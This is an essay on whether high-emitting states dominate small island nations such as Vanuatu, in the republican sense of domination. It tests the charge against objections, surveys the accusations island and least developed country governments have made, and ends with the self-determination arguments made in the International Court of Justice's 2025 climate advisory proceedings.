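### The conditions in Vanuatu

The two accounts can be tested together because both require that emitters change what the villagers can do. For Pettit, one way to interfere with a choice is to replace an option with one that carries a higher probability of some harm. This helps the islands' case about storms, because the villagers only need to show that emissions make it more dangerous to live on the coast, not that emissions caused any particular cyclone.

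The difference in power is extreme. Vanuatu emits so little that it can't return the risk or threaten to.

Dependency is also clear. Villagers can move inland or abroad only by giving up their gardens and customary land, and the country as a whole can't move at all, so it has no alternative like the swimmer's other coach.

Whether emitters act at will is less clear. Voters, courts and fuel prices limit what a government can do about energy. But these checks make governments accountable to people at home, and the republican test is whether the people subject to a power can control it. As Stilz describes it, the Paris Agreement lets each government decide its own contribution, so a government can approve a coal plant without permission from anyone in Vanuatu.

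Emitters have also acted with near impunity, at least until the International Court of Justice gave its opinion in 2025. Criticism does them some harm, though usually not much. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, so a somewhat higher legal risk would make the domination somewhat milder but would not end it.

The complaint might still really be about strong states in general. Maheshwari and Nyholm face the same objection about the cleaners, whose employers arguably dominated them already. They reply that a new risk can deepen existing domination or extend it to another part of life, as when an employer who controls a worker's hours also gains control over her health. Similarly, a rich country could always put pressure on Vanuatu through trade or aid, but emissions also give it power over whether Vanuatu's coast stays habitable, which is the only power the imaginary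 emitter with no navy would have.

A poor and friendless emitter might not have impunity, however, because stronger states could make it stop. Nobody can easily do that to the United States or China. Emissions give a state power over the coast, but whether anyone can check that power depends partly on the wider inequality that Smith describes, so emitting is not enough by itself to count as domination.

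### The same 1% risk

To see what the conditions for domination add to a complaint about harm, suppose two countries, Arland and Borland, run coal plants. Each country's plants add one percentage point to the chance that a storm surge will wreck a certain village within ten years. The village would lose $10 million, so each country imposes an expected loss of $100,000. If only the size of the risk matters, the villagers have the same complaint against both.

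Arland belongs to a treaty the island helped write. The treaty caps Arland's emissions at their present level. If Arland exceeds the cap, or if the island thinks the cap is too high, the island can take Arland to a tribunal that Arland doesn't control. The tribunal can order cuts, and if Arland doesn't make them, the other members suspend its trade privileges until it does. Borland emits the same amount because its present government prefers to.

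Arland doesn't dominate the village, because it can't raise the risk at will and would face consequences for trying, though it may still owe the villagers compensation. Borland can do as it likes without consequences, so it dominates the village even if its government sincerely cares about the islanders.

Some critics of republicanism would have a good reply to this, which is that Borland is simply the riskier neighbour. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, reports that these critics think people are unfree only in proportion to how likely interference is. Suppose there is a one in five chance that Borland's next government will expand coal and raise the added risk to 3%. The true risk from Borland is then 1.4% (four fifths of 1%, plus one fifth of 3%), so the two countries never imposed the same risk.

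The example still works if Arland's cap rises until it too imposes a 1.4% risk. The villagers now face equal danger from both countries, even allowing for a change of government in Borland. But they can still bring a case against Arland, while with Borland they can only hope that the next election goes their way. That difference is not one of probability. Someone may think it matters little, and if Borland's risk were much lower than Arland's, the villagers might sensibly prefer Borland. A republican can accept this, because domination is only one of several bad things.

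Laborde thinks that probability matters in some cases and not in others. If law and custom firmly back a person's will, as they backed a slave-owner's, he dominates however unlikely he is to interfere. If he needs to find allies at the right moment, as a violent police officer needs colleagues to cover for him, he dominates in proportion to how likely he is to find them. Borland looks more like the slave-owner, since other states treat its energy policy as its own business whoever is in office. Laborde adds that powerful states may be able to dominate even without supporting rules.

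It also matters who can enforce the rule and how easily a state can leave it. If Borland put a cap into its own law and only its own citizens could enforce it, the island would be no better off. If Arland could leave the treaty on a year's notice, the treaty would guarantee the village only a year's protection.

Many of the people at risk can't enforce anything because they aren't born yet. Katz (2017), in *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity*, finds that neorepublican theory can cover future people whose lives never overlap with the emitters', but only with different definitions from Pettit's and Lovett's. A state can do some of the enforcing for them because it outlives its citizens. Vanuatu could bring a case now on behalf of people who will live in the village in 2090, though by then no one will be able to hold those who made the decision accountable.

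### Emitters who aim at nobody

No energy ministry is trying to flood Vanuatu. This looks like a serious objection to the charge of domination, because Pettit wrote in 1997 that interference must be more or less intentional. Maheshwari and Nyholm disagree and count negligence as a way of dominating. One of their examples is the gas industry in the Dutch region of Groningen, which exposed residents to earthquakes, presumably without intending to.

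Langer distinguishes force from coercion, which must be intentional. A robber coerces his victim. Nurses who work extra shifts because their hospital is short of staff are forced to act against their will, although no manager may have wanted that result. He adds that states that affect one another have a duty to join in common institutions, whether or not they meant any harm.

This goes too far if it means that an agent can dominate without any idea of what it is doing. But present governments have been negotiating about climate damage since 1992, so they easily meet Pettit's awareness condition, which the mine-owners of 1850 did not. A minister who approves a coal plant chooses to build it and can foresee the damage its emissions will contribute to, even without intending to flood anyone. So the objection only narrows the claim to emissions whose effects the emitter understands.

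### Millions of acts

Climate damage comes from the acts of a great many people who share no plan, and some philosophers have tried to divide responsibility for it among them. Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, discusses John Nolt's estimate that an average American bears one two-billionth of the responsibility for the suffering or death of two billion people over the next thousand years. Nolt treats this as equivalent to responsibility for the suffering or death of one person.

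If the estimate is right, an American motorist bears some responsibility for climate harm, but her driving doesn't give her power over anyone. She can't choose to spare or flood a particular village, and sea levels will be much the same whether she drives or not.

Langer agrees that individuals don't dominate. In his view, climate harm happens only once combined emissions pass some threshold, so emitters control whether it happens only together. He concludes that they dominate collectively. But his third condition requires an agent that can decide on its own whether to use its position, and the world's emitters can't make decisions as a group.

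In Pettit's account, some group agents make plans as circumstances change, like a local council that looks for ways to keep residents safe. Others follow ready-made plans, like a team of lifeguards who know what to do when a swimmer gets cramp. In both kinds, the members openly share a goal, and each does their part because they expect the rest to do the same. An unorganised group, like the customers in the hostile café, can also dominate. But according to Laborde's summary of Lovett and Pettit's *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), the members' wills must converge, they must be aware of this, and they must have a strategy. Motorists in Texas and steelworkers in Hebei meet none of these conditions.

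This objection therefore defeats the claim that individual emitters dominate and the claim that emitters as a whole do, but not the claim that states do. A state is a group that makes plans, and it can change millions of private acts at once through taxes, permits and building rules.

A state still controls only part of the outcome. If all the harm came at a single threshold, as in Langer's model, one state's decision might make no difference. The model fits the collapse of an ice sheet better than gradual sea-level rise.

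Vanuatu's own boats and generators also add a minute amount to the risk for others, and nobody abroad can stop them. Taken literally, Maheshwari and Nyholm's account implies that Vanuatu dominates Bangladesh. They discuss a similar problem about people playing frisbee in a park, who might hit someone with a stray throw. They reply that imposing such a risk may involve a little domination, which is a reason against it, but one that other considerations easily outweigh. The implication about Vanuatu is tolerable as long as the charge of domination comes in degrees. But "exposing others to climate risk is domination" is then too crude to be useful without some indication of how much risk there is and what it threatens.

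### Emissions people need

In 1993, Henry Shue distinguished subsistence emissions, which people need to live, from luxury emissions. He thought it unfair to ask poor people to give up necessities so that richer people could keep their luxuries. It would therefore be perverse to say that a farmer dominates others by growing rice or cooking dinner.

A household whose only fuel is charcoal can't stop burning it without going hungry, so it doesn't impose the risk at will and lacks the discretion that domination requires. Maheshwari and Nyholm could also answer, as they do about frisbee, that the household's need outweighs the reason against the risk. The first answer is better because it shows that there is no domination to excuse.

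Langer illustrates why this matters with a case in which harm follows only if three parties all emit. Two of them, Europe and the United States, show every sign of continuing. If we take their behaviour as given, the emissions of the third, a poor southern country, would cause the harm, so that country must stop. Langer calls this absurd because it treats the rich countries' decisions as if those countries had no control over them.

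The exemption applies only narrowly to governments. A ministry that could supply the same households with either coal or solar power has a choice that the households lack. Like India's government, it may dominate even if it has good reasons.

The objection also doesn't cover much of what rich countries emit. The least developed countries emit an average of 1.7 tonnes per person, and subsistence probably takes more in a cold country built around cars. Even if it takes twice as much, about four fifths of American emissions, at 18 tonnes per person, and more than two thirds of Chinese emissions, at 11, are above subsistence. The comparison is rough, but no plausible correction would make most American emissions count as subsistence. The objection narrows the claim to emissions a state could cut without depriving people of necessities.

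### Harm as a by-product

On Stilz's account, interference means imposing burdens on people so that they act on someone else's judgement. A master does this when he gives a slave orders. The owners of a coal plant don't do this to the villagers affected by its emissions, because they don't care whether the villagers stay, build a wall or move to Fiji. If Stilz's account is right, emissions alone don't dominate the villagers, though they may have seriously harmed them.

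Langer would reply that the villagers leave their homes against their will because of what other people decided. But his account of force seems too broad. Pettit mentions workers whose hard-earned skills become useless when a new technology arrives. Because of other people's actions, they will be poor if they stay in their old trade, so on Langer's account they too leave it against their will. Pettit treats this as a deprivation that nobody intended. The workers can demand help from the state, which can put things right, but there may be no offender for them to accuse.

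Maheshwari and Nyholm point instead to how people rearrange their lives around a risk. Someone who fears attack in the street may take taxis everywhere or stop going out. Villagers likewise move gardens uphill and put off repairing houses they may have to abandon. But they would do the same if the danger were entirely natural, so changed behaviour doesn't show domination either.

The villagers differ from people facing a natural hazard, and from Pettit's workers, because identifiable governments know about the risk to the villagers, can raise or lower it, and need not answer to them. Under Pettit's definition of interference, which includes making a bad outcome more likely, this is enough for domination. The objection therefore narrows the claim to damage that a particular agent knows it can increase or reduce.

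Even so, this power is cruder than a master's. A high emitter's emissions can make it impossible for villagers to stay in their village, but the emitter can't use that harm to control which of the remaining options they choose. To get Vanuatu to do something in particular, it would have to use its bargaining power.

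## What have small island and least developed states accused high emitters of?

Vulnerable governments were accusing high emitters nearly thirty years before Smith described the emitters' power as domination, and they have mostly used other words. They have said that emissions threaten their survival or amount to aggression, that rich countries break their promises, that small states get no real say, and that all this is a kind of colonialism. Some of these accusations are much closer than others to the philosophers' charge of domination.

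### The death of a nation

In April 1987 unusually high waves flooded a quarter of the urban land in Malé, the capital of the Maldives, and damaged the country's only international airport. President Maumoon Abdul Gayoom described the damage to the UN General Assembly later that year. He said a two-metre rise in sea level would be "the death of a nation" because it would virtually submerge all 1,190 islands.

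In the speech, which the Maldives President's Office has published, Gayoom blamed "industrial progress in the developed world" and said the Maldives had not contributed to the catastrophe. He added that rich countries had the wealth and land to defend themselves, while small states had to prepare sooner and with less. Smith's argument starts from the same inequality. But Gayoom didn't complain that nobody could hold the emitters to account. He had begun by setting international politics aside, and he asked for research, help with monitoring the sea and a collective commitment to act. He attributed the damage to "the errors of a few", and a country can be harmed by others' errors without being under their power.

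In November 1989 the Maldives hosted a conference of small states on sea-level rise. The country's UN ambassador sent the resulting declaration to the General Assembly under the title *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (Manikfan 1989). The conference also called for a working group, which became AOSIS, according to the Maldives President's Office.

Island leaders have repeated the claim about survival ever since. In the *Nadi Bay Declaration on Climate Crisis 2019* (2019), Pacific leaders cited a scientific warning that coral atoll nations could become uninhabitable as early as 2030. In 2021 President Ibrahim Mohamed Solih told the General Assembly that the difference between 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming was "a death sentence for the Maldives" (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2021). AOSIS (2025) linked the International Court of Justice's forthcoming opinion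 to the islands' "very survival" and spoke of "a crisis we did not cause". The *Suva + Declaration on Climate Change* (2026), issued by the Pacific Elders' Voice, a private group rather than a government body, recalls a 2018 regional statement that climate change is the greatest single threat to Pacific peoples.

This charge shows how much the islands have to lose, but little about whether anyone has power over them, because an asteroid could also end a nation. Solih's phrase "death sentence" comes a little closer to a claim about power, since it implies that someone imposed the sentence.

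### Terrorism, aggression and warfare

Tuvalu's prime minister, Sopoanga (2003), in *Statement by The Honourable Saufatu Sopoanga OBE*, told the General Assembly that the threat from rising seas was no different from "a slow and insidious form of terrorism against us". He had spent much of the speech on actual terrorism because bombers had recently killed UN staff in Iraq. In a milder version of the speech, held in a database of UN speeches, he only likens the threat to terrorism. He didn't call any government a terrorist in either version. He wanted the industrialised countries to ratify the Kyoto Protocol (the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for them), cut emissions first and make up for their past emissions.

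In the same speech he thanked Tuvalu's development partners for helping it enjoy a "peaceful and equal co-existence with the rest of the world". A country that thought itself dominated would be unlikely to say that, though the prime minister may have been flattering donors.

At an African Union summit in January 2007, President Yoweri Museveni of Uganda, a landlocked least developed country, called global warming "an act of aggression" by the developed world against Africans, according to openDemocracy's *Africans and climate change*, by a journalist who covered the summit. The leaders had just heard a talk by Nicholas Stern, a British official who had reviewed the economics of climate change, and many resented a lecture from a big polluting country. Burkina Faso's president said that polluters should pay, and Nigeria's called for compensation. Museveni also wanted compensation, according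 to *Climate change as the 'new' security threat* (2007). AFP's *African Leaders Urge Rich Nations To Do More To Curb Global Warming* (2007) reported that the summit's joint statement left out the charge of aggression and asked industrialised countries to respect the principle of "pay as you pollute".

A few months later Namibia, which is neither a small island nor a least developed country, told the UN Security Council that developing countries had suffered "what could be described as low intensity biological or chemical warfare". New Era printed the statement in *Urgent Need to Curb Greenhouse Gas Emissions*.

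These words are stronger than Gayoom's because they imply an attacker. But aggression ordinarily means that one state uses armed force against another, and high emitters weren't trying to hurt Uganda. The term "slow violence", which *Global Surpluses of Extraction and Slow Climate Violence* (O'Sullivan, Omukuti and Ryder, 2022) takes from the writer Rob Nixon, fits better because it doesn't require anyone to have planned an attack. It means environmental harm that builds up over decades, so that few people notice it and those responsible escape blame.

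Even so, domination is a position that someone can hold without committing any violence, as a kind master does. The African leaders sought compensation, which answers a complaint about damage but would leave the emitters as free as before to cause more.

### Rights the islands kept

On 5 June 1991, while governments were drafting the climate convention, Vanuatu submitted a paper on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). It proposed that the convention leave existing international rules on liability for damage unaffected, and that whoever damaged the environment be responsible for repairing it. A draft from that August still had a clause on liability, but the final treaty did not. Nauru (2024) recounted this history in a letter to the International Court of Justice.

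Fiji, Kiribati, Nauru, Papua New Guinea and Tuvalu responded with declarations when they signed or ratified the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). Fiji declared that its signature did not "constitute a renunciation of any rights under international law" concerning state responsibility for climate damage. State responsibility is the law on what a state owes when it breaks an international obligation. The UNFCCC's *Declarations Status of Ratification of the Convention* contains the wording, but prints a declaration by Solomon Islands under Tuvalu's name. Nine states later made similar declarations about the Paris Agreement: Nauru and Tuvalu again, the Cook Islands, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Niue, Solomon Islands, Vanuatu and the Philippines. According to Nauru, no other party objected to any of them.

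The islands could see that joining a treaty with no liability clause might later look like giving up liability claims, so their declarations preserved any claims they might one day bring against the emitters. This makes the declarations directly relevant to domination, even though they contain no accusations.

The islands were also asserting that international law already bound the emitters, which seems to contradict Smith's premise that nothing holds emitters to account. Both can be true if a right does little to restrain emitters until a court applies it. The islands kept these rights for about thirty years before they took the question to an international court.

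### Broken promises

Small island and least developed states had also complained of many unkept commitments. In 2003 Sopoanga protested that the large donors were not giving the 0.7% of national income they had promised in aid. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, Sudan chaired the Group of 77 and China (G77), the main bloc of developing countries, to which many island states belong. In *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, Nafie (2009) accused developed countries of trying to dismantle the Kyoto Protocol. He said they had agreed to negotiate new targets under it, but that the working group responsible had missed every deadline.

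On 31 October 2021, the first day of that year's UN climate conference, the prime ministers of Tuvalu and of Antigua and Barbuda set up a commission of small island states on climate change and international law. Gallagher (2021), the head of the Commonwealth Foundation, wrote in *Climate justice* that the islands would no longer wait patiently while the rich and powerful left their pledges unfulfilled. Vanuatu's prime minister, Napat (2025), made a similar complaint in *Vanuatu Statement Ahead Of Landmark International Court Of Justice Advisory Opinion*. He said that Vanuatu had gone to the International Court of Justice because the climate convention and the Paris Agreement were not producing action fast enough, and that he hoped the court's opinion would help to move the world "from promises to accountability".

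Napat was asking for accountability as well as for promises to be kept, so keeping them would not have fully met his complaint. His demand is very close to what republicans demand, though he reached it through disappointment with two treaties and not through a theory of freedom.

### The last night in Copenhagen

Complaints about who makes the decisions come even closer to a charge of domination, and more of them arose from the Copenhagen conference than from any other meeting. Nafie said that the organisers had "imposed upon us" a complicated set of consultations in the second week, and that many G77 delegations were too small to attend them all.

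A group of heads of government, mostly from major economies but some from vulnerable countries, then negotiated the Copenhagen Accord among themselves. At about 3 a.m. on 19 December, Denmark's prime minister presented it to the full conference and gave delegates an hour to read it. Bolivia objected to having 60 minutes to decide on the lives of millions. Tuvalu's delegate said the leaders had shown disrespect by announcing a deal before bringing it to the conference. He said they had offered his country money "to betray our people and sell our future", and he refused. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) records all this. It also records that Papua New Guinea had earlier demanded that decisions be made by two-thirds majority, so that one government could no longer block the rest.

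Lumumba Di-Aping, the G77's Sudanese chief negotiator, spoke the best-known words of the conference. On 8 December he wept in front of about a hundred African campaigners and members of parliament and told them, "We have been asked to sign a suicide pact." Welz (2009), who was in the room, reports in *Lumumba Di-Aping* that Di-Aping called a 2°C limit "climate fascism" and described the rich countries' plans as a colonisation of the sky, because each of their citizens would go on emitting far more than an African could. Di-Aping added that the $10 billion on offer would not buy enough coffins.

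On the last night, Di-Aping called the accord an "incineration pact" and compared the values behind it to those that had sent six million people to the furnaces. Britain's climate minister called the comparison disgusting, and Grenada was among the countries that asked Sudan to withdraw it. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan climate negotiator ‘Holocaust’ remarks prompt angry response* (2009) quotes him as saying the pact's purpose was "to maintain the economic dependence of a few countries". That may be an accusation about power, but it's unclear who was supposed to depend on whom.

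The Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the last of these outbursts to Sudan alone, although writers often treat them as the position of the whole bloc. The G77's official statement that day was much more positive. In *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, Ibrahim (2009), who was also from Sudan, said he was "truly excited by the very positive and constructive outcome".

In the Bulletin's account, nobody in Copenhagen framed the complaint as one about self-determination, although Venezuela protested at the lack of respect for sovereign nations. Sopoanga had mentioned self-determination twice in 2003, once as a UN principle that had served Tuvalu well and once on behalf of Taiwan. The island states later gave it more emphasis in court.

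The word "domination" is rarer. Neither it nor "colonialism" appears in the full texts of the speeches by Gayoom, Sopoanga, Nafie and Napat, or in the AOSIS statement of 2025. Tuvalu's protest about the accord comes closest in substance to a charge of domination. Its delegate objected that a few powerful governments had settled his country's future among themselves and then offered to pay for its consent, an objection that would apply even if the deal had been a good one.

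### Environmental colonialism

The charge of colonialism began as a defence of some emitters. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, a research group in Washington, ranked countries by their contribution to global warming and put China fourth and India fifth. *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (Agarwal and Narain, 1991) called this ranking "environmental colonialism". Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, borrowed the phrase from a Californian energy project, which had used it to warn that governments might exploit the climate issue to push older agendas against the South.

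They feared that the coming climate convention would restrict coal, rice growing and livestock in countries that had barely begun to develop. They also asked why anyone would treat the methane from a subsistence farmer's paddy field like the carbon dioxide from an American car, and complained that the institute had not separated the "survival emissions" of the poor from the "luxury emissions" of the rich. Shue drew much the same distinction two years later.

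They objected mainly to the institute's arithmetic. By the institute's figures, people emitted 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide each year, of which oceans and vegetation absorbed 17,500 million and 13,600 million stayed in the air. The institute divided this remainder among countries in proportion to their emissions, so the biggest emitters got credit for most of the absorption.

Agarwal and Narain divided the absorption equally among the world's people instead. India, with 16.2% of the population, was then entitled to emit about 2,800 million tonnes and emitted only about 1,050 million. The United States was entitled to about 830 million and emitted about 4,550 million. Countries that stayed within their share could sell the rest to those that exceeded it. The two methods give very different lists of who is to blame, here in millions of tonnes of carbon equivalent a year for all the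 main greenhouse gases:

| | World Resources Institute | Agarwal and Narain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,000 | 1,532 |
| Soviet Union | 690 | 730 |
| Brazil | 610 | 1,017 |
| China | 380 | outside the top 15 |
| India | 230 | outside the top 15 |
| Myanmar | 77 | 81 |
| Laos | outside the top 15 | 78 |

The method assigns no blame to India and China, but it does blame some other poor countries. Myanmar and Laos, both least developed countries at the time, rank among the fifteen worst offenders, presumably because they were clearing a lot of forest and had small populations. Brazil moves up to second place, although Agarwal and Narain thought the institute had greatly exaggerated Brazil's deforestation by treating one exceptional year as typical of the decade.

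They concluded that India could double its carbon dioxide emissions without threatening the climate. Their premises support this as a claim about fair shares, but not as a claim about the atmosphere. If India's emissions had doubled while everyone else's stayed the same, and the oceans and forests had absorbed no more than before, the amount left in the air each year would have risen by nearly 8%. The geographer Harold Brookfield agreed that they had raised real issues but accused them of "ingenious data manipulation of their own", in India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*. Another reply, by Zhao Songqiao, ran under the heading "Environmental colonialism: Term too strong" in Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*.

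Their complaint is partly about power. Agarwal and Narain wrote that the West was thrusting rules and discipline on the Third World, and republicans object to rules that rich countries write and poor ones must obey. But Agarwal and Narain meant the power to limit other countries' emissions. Museveni made the same complaint in *Europe's failure to meet its climate goals should not be Africa's problem* (UG Mirror, 2022). He wrote that Europeans were switching their coal plants back on while telling Africans to leave fossil fuels alone, and called this a "reprehensible double standard".

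### Climate colonialism

Later writers use a very similar phrase to mean something else. In The Conversation's *How a Green New Deal could exploit developing countries*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò defines climate colonialism as foreign domination that grows through climate initiatives which exploit poorer nations' resources or compromise their sovereignty. For example, he cites a 2014 report that thousands of Ugandans, Mozambicans and Tanzanians had faced eviction and food shortages because Norwegian companies bought East African forest land for carbon offsets. He also worries that solar plants in North Africa may supply Europe while millions south of the Sahara have no electricity. Blomfield has a similar worry about payments for protecting forests.

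Táíwò notes that other people use "climate colonialism" to mean that former colonies suffer from a crisis that their colonisers' emissions did most to cause. His own later use of the term partly overlaps with this. In *The Case for Climate Reparations*, Táíwò and Cibralic compare climate colonialism to an apartheid between countries, in which those who can afford protection buy it and the rest suffer the damage. They trace the difference in wealth to slavery and empire, and propose reparations as the alternative.

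The governments mostly do not use the word "domination", but scholars do. The version closest to a charge of domination appears in the introduction to an interview with Táíwò (Marshall, *Philosophy from the Black Radical Tradition*). It says that the effects of climate change limit how the countries of the global South can govern themselves, and may reverse what they have gained since independence. On this account, the emissions themselves cause the loss of self-rule. LPE Project's *What Will Worldmaking Require?* describes Táíwò's project as an attempt to create a world free from domination.

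### Why the islands and the large developing emitters part ways

Agarwal and Narain mentioned the Maldives as a country that might disappear, and probably thought of it as an ally. But the islands and India want different things from a climate agreement. The islands need the world's total emissions to fall, whoever produces them. India, with low emissions per person and hundreds of millions of poor people, cares first about its share of that total.

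In 1991 both could hope to get what they wanted if the rich countries cut deeply enough. Cuts by those countries alone would no longer be enough. The United States, the European Union and Russia together produced about 22% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, so more than three quarters would have remained even if they had emitted nothing. China and India produced about 38%.

The split was already plain in Copenhagen. AOSIS wanted warming kept below 1.5°C and emissions cuts from all major emitters. In its official statement, the G77 asked for binding targets for developed countries and described development and the end of poverty as developing countries' "first and overriding priorities". When Tuvalu proposed a new protocol to the convention, AOSIS wanted a formal working group to discuss it. India, China and Saudi Arabia opposed both. The G77's other members also disagreed about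 the accord. Lesotho, speaking for the least developed countries, and Grenada, speaking for AOSIS, supported it, while Di-Aping was reportedly angry with China and India for agreeing to it.

The Mail & Guardian reported that India's ambassador had made a similar argument in the 2007 Security Council debate, saying that emissions cuts by developed countries would considerably reduce threats to peace.

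The choice of word therefore matters to an island government. A minister can accuse high emitters of "colonialism" without offending the largest members of the G77, because the word refers to Europe and North America. "Domination", as Smith defines it, applies to China as much as to the United States, and to some extent to India. Museveni came close to saying this in 2014, when he repeated the charge of aggression at a UN climate summit. This time he blamed North American countries, European countries and "some of the Asian countries", according to New Vision's *Museveni addresses UN on climate change* (2014), but he didn't name the Asian countries.

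## What did the International Court of Justice make of the claim?

The islands could not take most of these accusations to court as they stood, because no rule of international law mentions climate colonialism. They also could not easily sue a large emitter, because the International Court of Justice hears a dispute between two states only if both consent. But the court also gives advisory opinions on legal questions from UN bodies. These opinions carry authority but, unlike judgments, are not binding. The General Assembly can request one, and no emitter can veto the request.

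Palau announced in 2011 that it and the Marshall Islands would seek an advisory opinion on climate change. The request that succeeded started in 2019 with students in an environmental law course at the University of the South Pacific. They were frustrated that governments had done so little to keep their climate treaty commitments, so they campaigned for an opinion, and Vanuatu's government took up the idea. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, credits the small islands of the Pacific and the Caribbean with leading the diplomacy. Vanuatu and its allies held three rounds of consultations with other governments, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, which puts the number of sponsors at 105. The Melanesian Spearhead Group counts 132, perhaps because more governments signed up late. The UN General Assembly adopted the request by consensus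 on 29 March 2023.

The UN General Assembly asked the court what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow for states that have caused significant harm, in particular to small island developing states and to present and future generations. Neither question is about whether emitters hold power over anyone, and neither mentions self-determination. But the Assembly told the court to have particular regard to the UN Charter and the two human rights covenants of 1966, and the first article of each covenant gives all peoples the right of self-determination. The islands could therefore put their complaint about subjugation in legal terms.

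### A right made for colonies

The right to self-determination developed as a legal argument against empire. In its 1960 declaration on colonial independence, the General Assembly condemned the subjection of peoples to "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation". International law therefore already addressed domination, but the governments that voted for the declaration were thinking of foreign powers ruling other people's territory. The lawyer Dave-Inder Comar writes in *The ICJ's Historic Nod to Self-Determination and Climate Change Impacts* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that until 2025 the court had applied the right only to decolonisation and occupation.

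The Melanesian Spearhead Group (2024) had reason to want it applied more widely. Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu formed the group in 1988, not long after their own independence, to support Melanesians still under colonial rule. New Caledonia's Kanak independence movement was an original member. The court lets some international organisations, as well as states, take part, so the Kanak movement was heard through the group.

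In written comments filed in August 2024, the Melanesian Spearhead Group said that most of the peoples concerned had already suffered violations of self-determination through "colonial subjugation" and were now suffering them again through climate change. To support the second claim, it used a test from the court's opinion a month earlier on Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory. In that opinion, the court held that the right to self-determination includes a people's territorial integrity, its control over its natural resources, and its freedom to choose its political status and pursue its own development. The group argued that emissions had damaged all of these.

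Its example of lost resources was the Ouara Tribe, who live on a small island off New Caledonia where French colonisers moved their ancestors in the late 1800s. Salt water has ruined their gardens of water taro, a staple food that they also need for ceremonies. Under the covenants, a people must never lose its own means of subsistence. But the tribe says the water taro was gone by 1975, so the emissions of the past fifty years can't have caused that loss. Those emissions could have contributed to the later floods the tribe describes, which reached a metre deep inside houses, and to the shrinking of the land for gardens.

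The group cited Vunidogoloa, a village in Fiji that had to move because of the rising sea, as an example of lost territory. Its former headman, Sailosi Ramatu, told the group that the land gives his people their identity, and that when the sea washes the land away, it is like killing them.

The comparison with the Palestinian case has a weakness. An occupier controls the land whose resources it takes, and in 2024 the court spoke of acts "aimed at" dispersing a population. No high emitter controls Fiji's coast or wants its villagers to leave. The group therefore had to argue that states must prevent damage to other peoples' self-determination even when they don't intend it. It argued that this duty has existed since at least 1945, when the UN Charter made self-determination one of the organisation's purposes. It also argued that the duty requires states to stop causing significant harm to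 the climate, help affected peoples adapt, and repair the damage already done.

### The yam and the high chief

The group's most striking evidence concerns self-government. Yakel, on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, is a *kastom* village, whose people have chosen to keep their traditional way of life. They choose their high chief, the Ialmalu, during a dance called the Toka, the most important part of a four-day ceremony. The dance requires yams because they give the dancers energy and the villagers regard the yam as the chief of the crops.

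Mangau Iokai, an elder who inherited the role of caretaker of the yam, told the group that the crop had struggled for more than a decade as the seasons became erratic and the rain heavier, and that nobody in Yakel had managed to grow it for the past four years. The village now holds the ceremony less often, and he doubts that it will survive. He wouldn't use yams from elsewhere because they would have no connection with the place or its spirits.

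Yakel is losing food, which others could replace, and also its way of deciding who governs, so the example belongs under self-determination as well as harm. However, the evidence is local testimony. Anyone bringing a claim against a particular emitter would need to show how much of the change in Tanna's rain comes from global warming.

The group made a similar argument about Vanuatu as a whole, using statements by the country's own officials. Abraham Nasak said the government can carry out only projects lasting one to three months, because it never gets longer than that between disasters. Peter Korisa Kamil, who heads the disaster recovery unit, said a cyclone can wreck a newly sealed road, and the country then has to borrow to rebuild it. Five category 4 or 5 cyclones struck between 2017 and 2023. But Vanuatu's figures show no rise in the number of severe cyclones passing near the country,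 so the argument depends on warming having made these storms more destructive.

All this makes Vanuatu rely more on foreign aid, often as loans with conditions. Rothina Ilo Noka, the director of women's affairs, said, "I am scared of the strings that may be attached". The Melanesian Spearhead Group concluded that such forced dependence itself violates self-determination, because the country can no longer decide its own future freely.

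Vanuatu devoted thirteen paragraphs of its own written statement to self-determination, and Nauru devoted ten. The Organisation of African, Caribbean and Pacific States, a much larger bloc, also raised it, and argued that the injustice of climate change can't be separated from the injustices of racism, colonialism and resource extraction. Both the Organisation and the Melanesian group invoked the prohibition of genocide, but the court did not include it in its list of the most directly relevant law.

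Most participants did not address self-determination. The Melanesian group says that about a third of the written statements did, but its own list has 26 out of 91, or 29%. Some came from unexpected participants, such as Liechtenstein, Albania and Singapore. The list includes none of the seven largest contributors to warming. It also omits AOSIS, although AOSIS filed a statement and speaks for the islands in the climate talks.

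### What the high emitters replied

The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia are not on that list either, so by the Melanesian Spearhead Group's count they did not address self-determination in their written statements. Self-determination rests partly on human rights law, and the group says all three argued that this law does not apply to climate change. The United States wrote that human rights treaties contain no "express or implied requirements for State Parties to mitigate GHG emissions". France said that protecting the climate was not the purpose of these treaties, and the group cites the British statement for a similar view.

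An opponent chose these quotations, and the full arguments may be subtler. As the group reports them, the arguments matter here because the human rights covenants also contain the right of self-determination. If the covenants don't cover emissions, the islands have to rely on the UN Charter and customary international law, the rules states follow because they regard them as binding. The group replied that human rights treaties aren't about poverty or disease either, so the same reasoning would stop them from applying to almost any real problem.

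As a second defence, the United States and Australia argued that even if a state's human rights duties covered climate policy, it would owe them only to people at home. The group also attributes this argument to China, Russia, Germany and Canada. It is a respectable legal position, since many human rights treaties tie a state's duties to its own territory or jurisdiction. But it also comes close to the situation republicans object to, in which a government would have to justify a coal plant to its own residents but would owe no justification to villagers in Vanuatu.

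The court's opinion reports several more objections without saying who made them. Some participants argued that the duty to prevent environmental harm covers only direct damage across a border, like fumes from a factory. Others said that no single state could be held responsible because too many had contributed, or that nobody could prove what had caused a particular loss.

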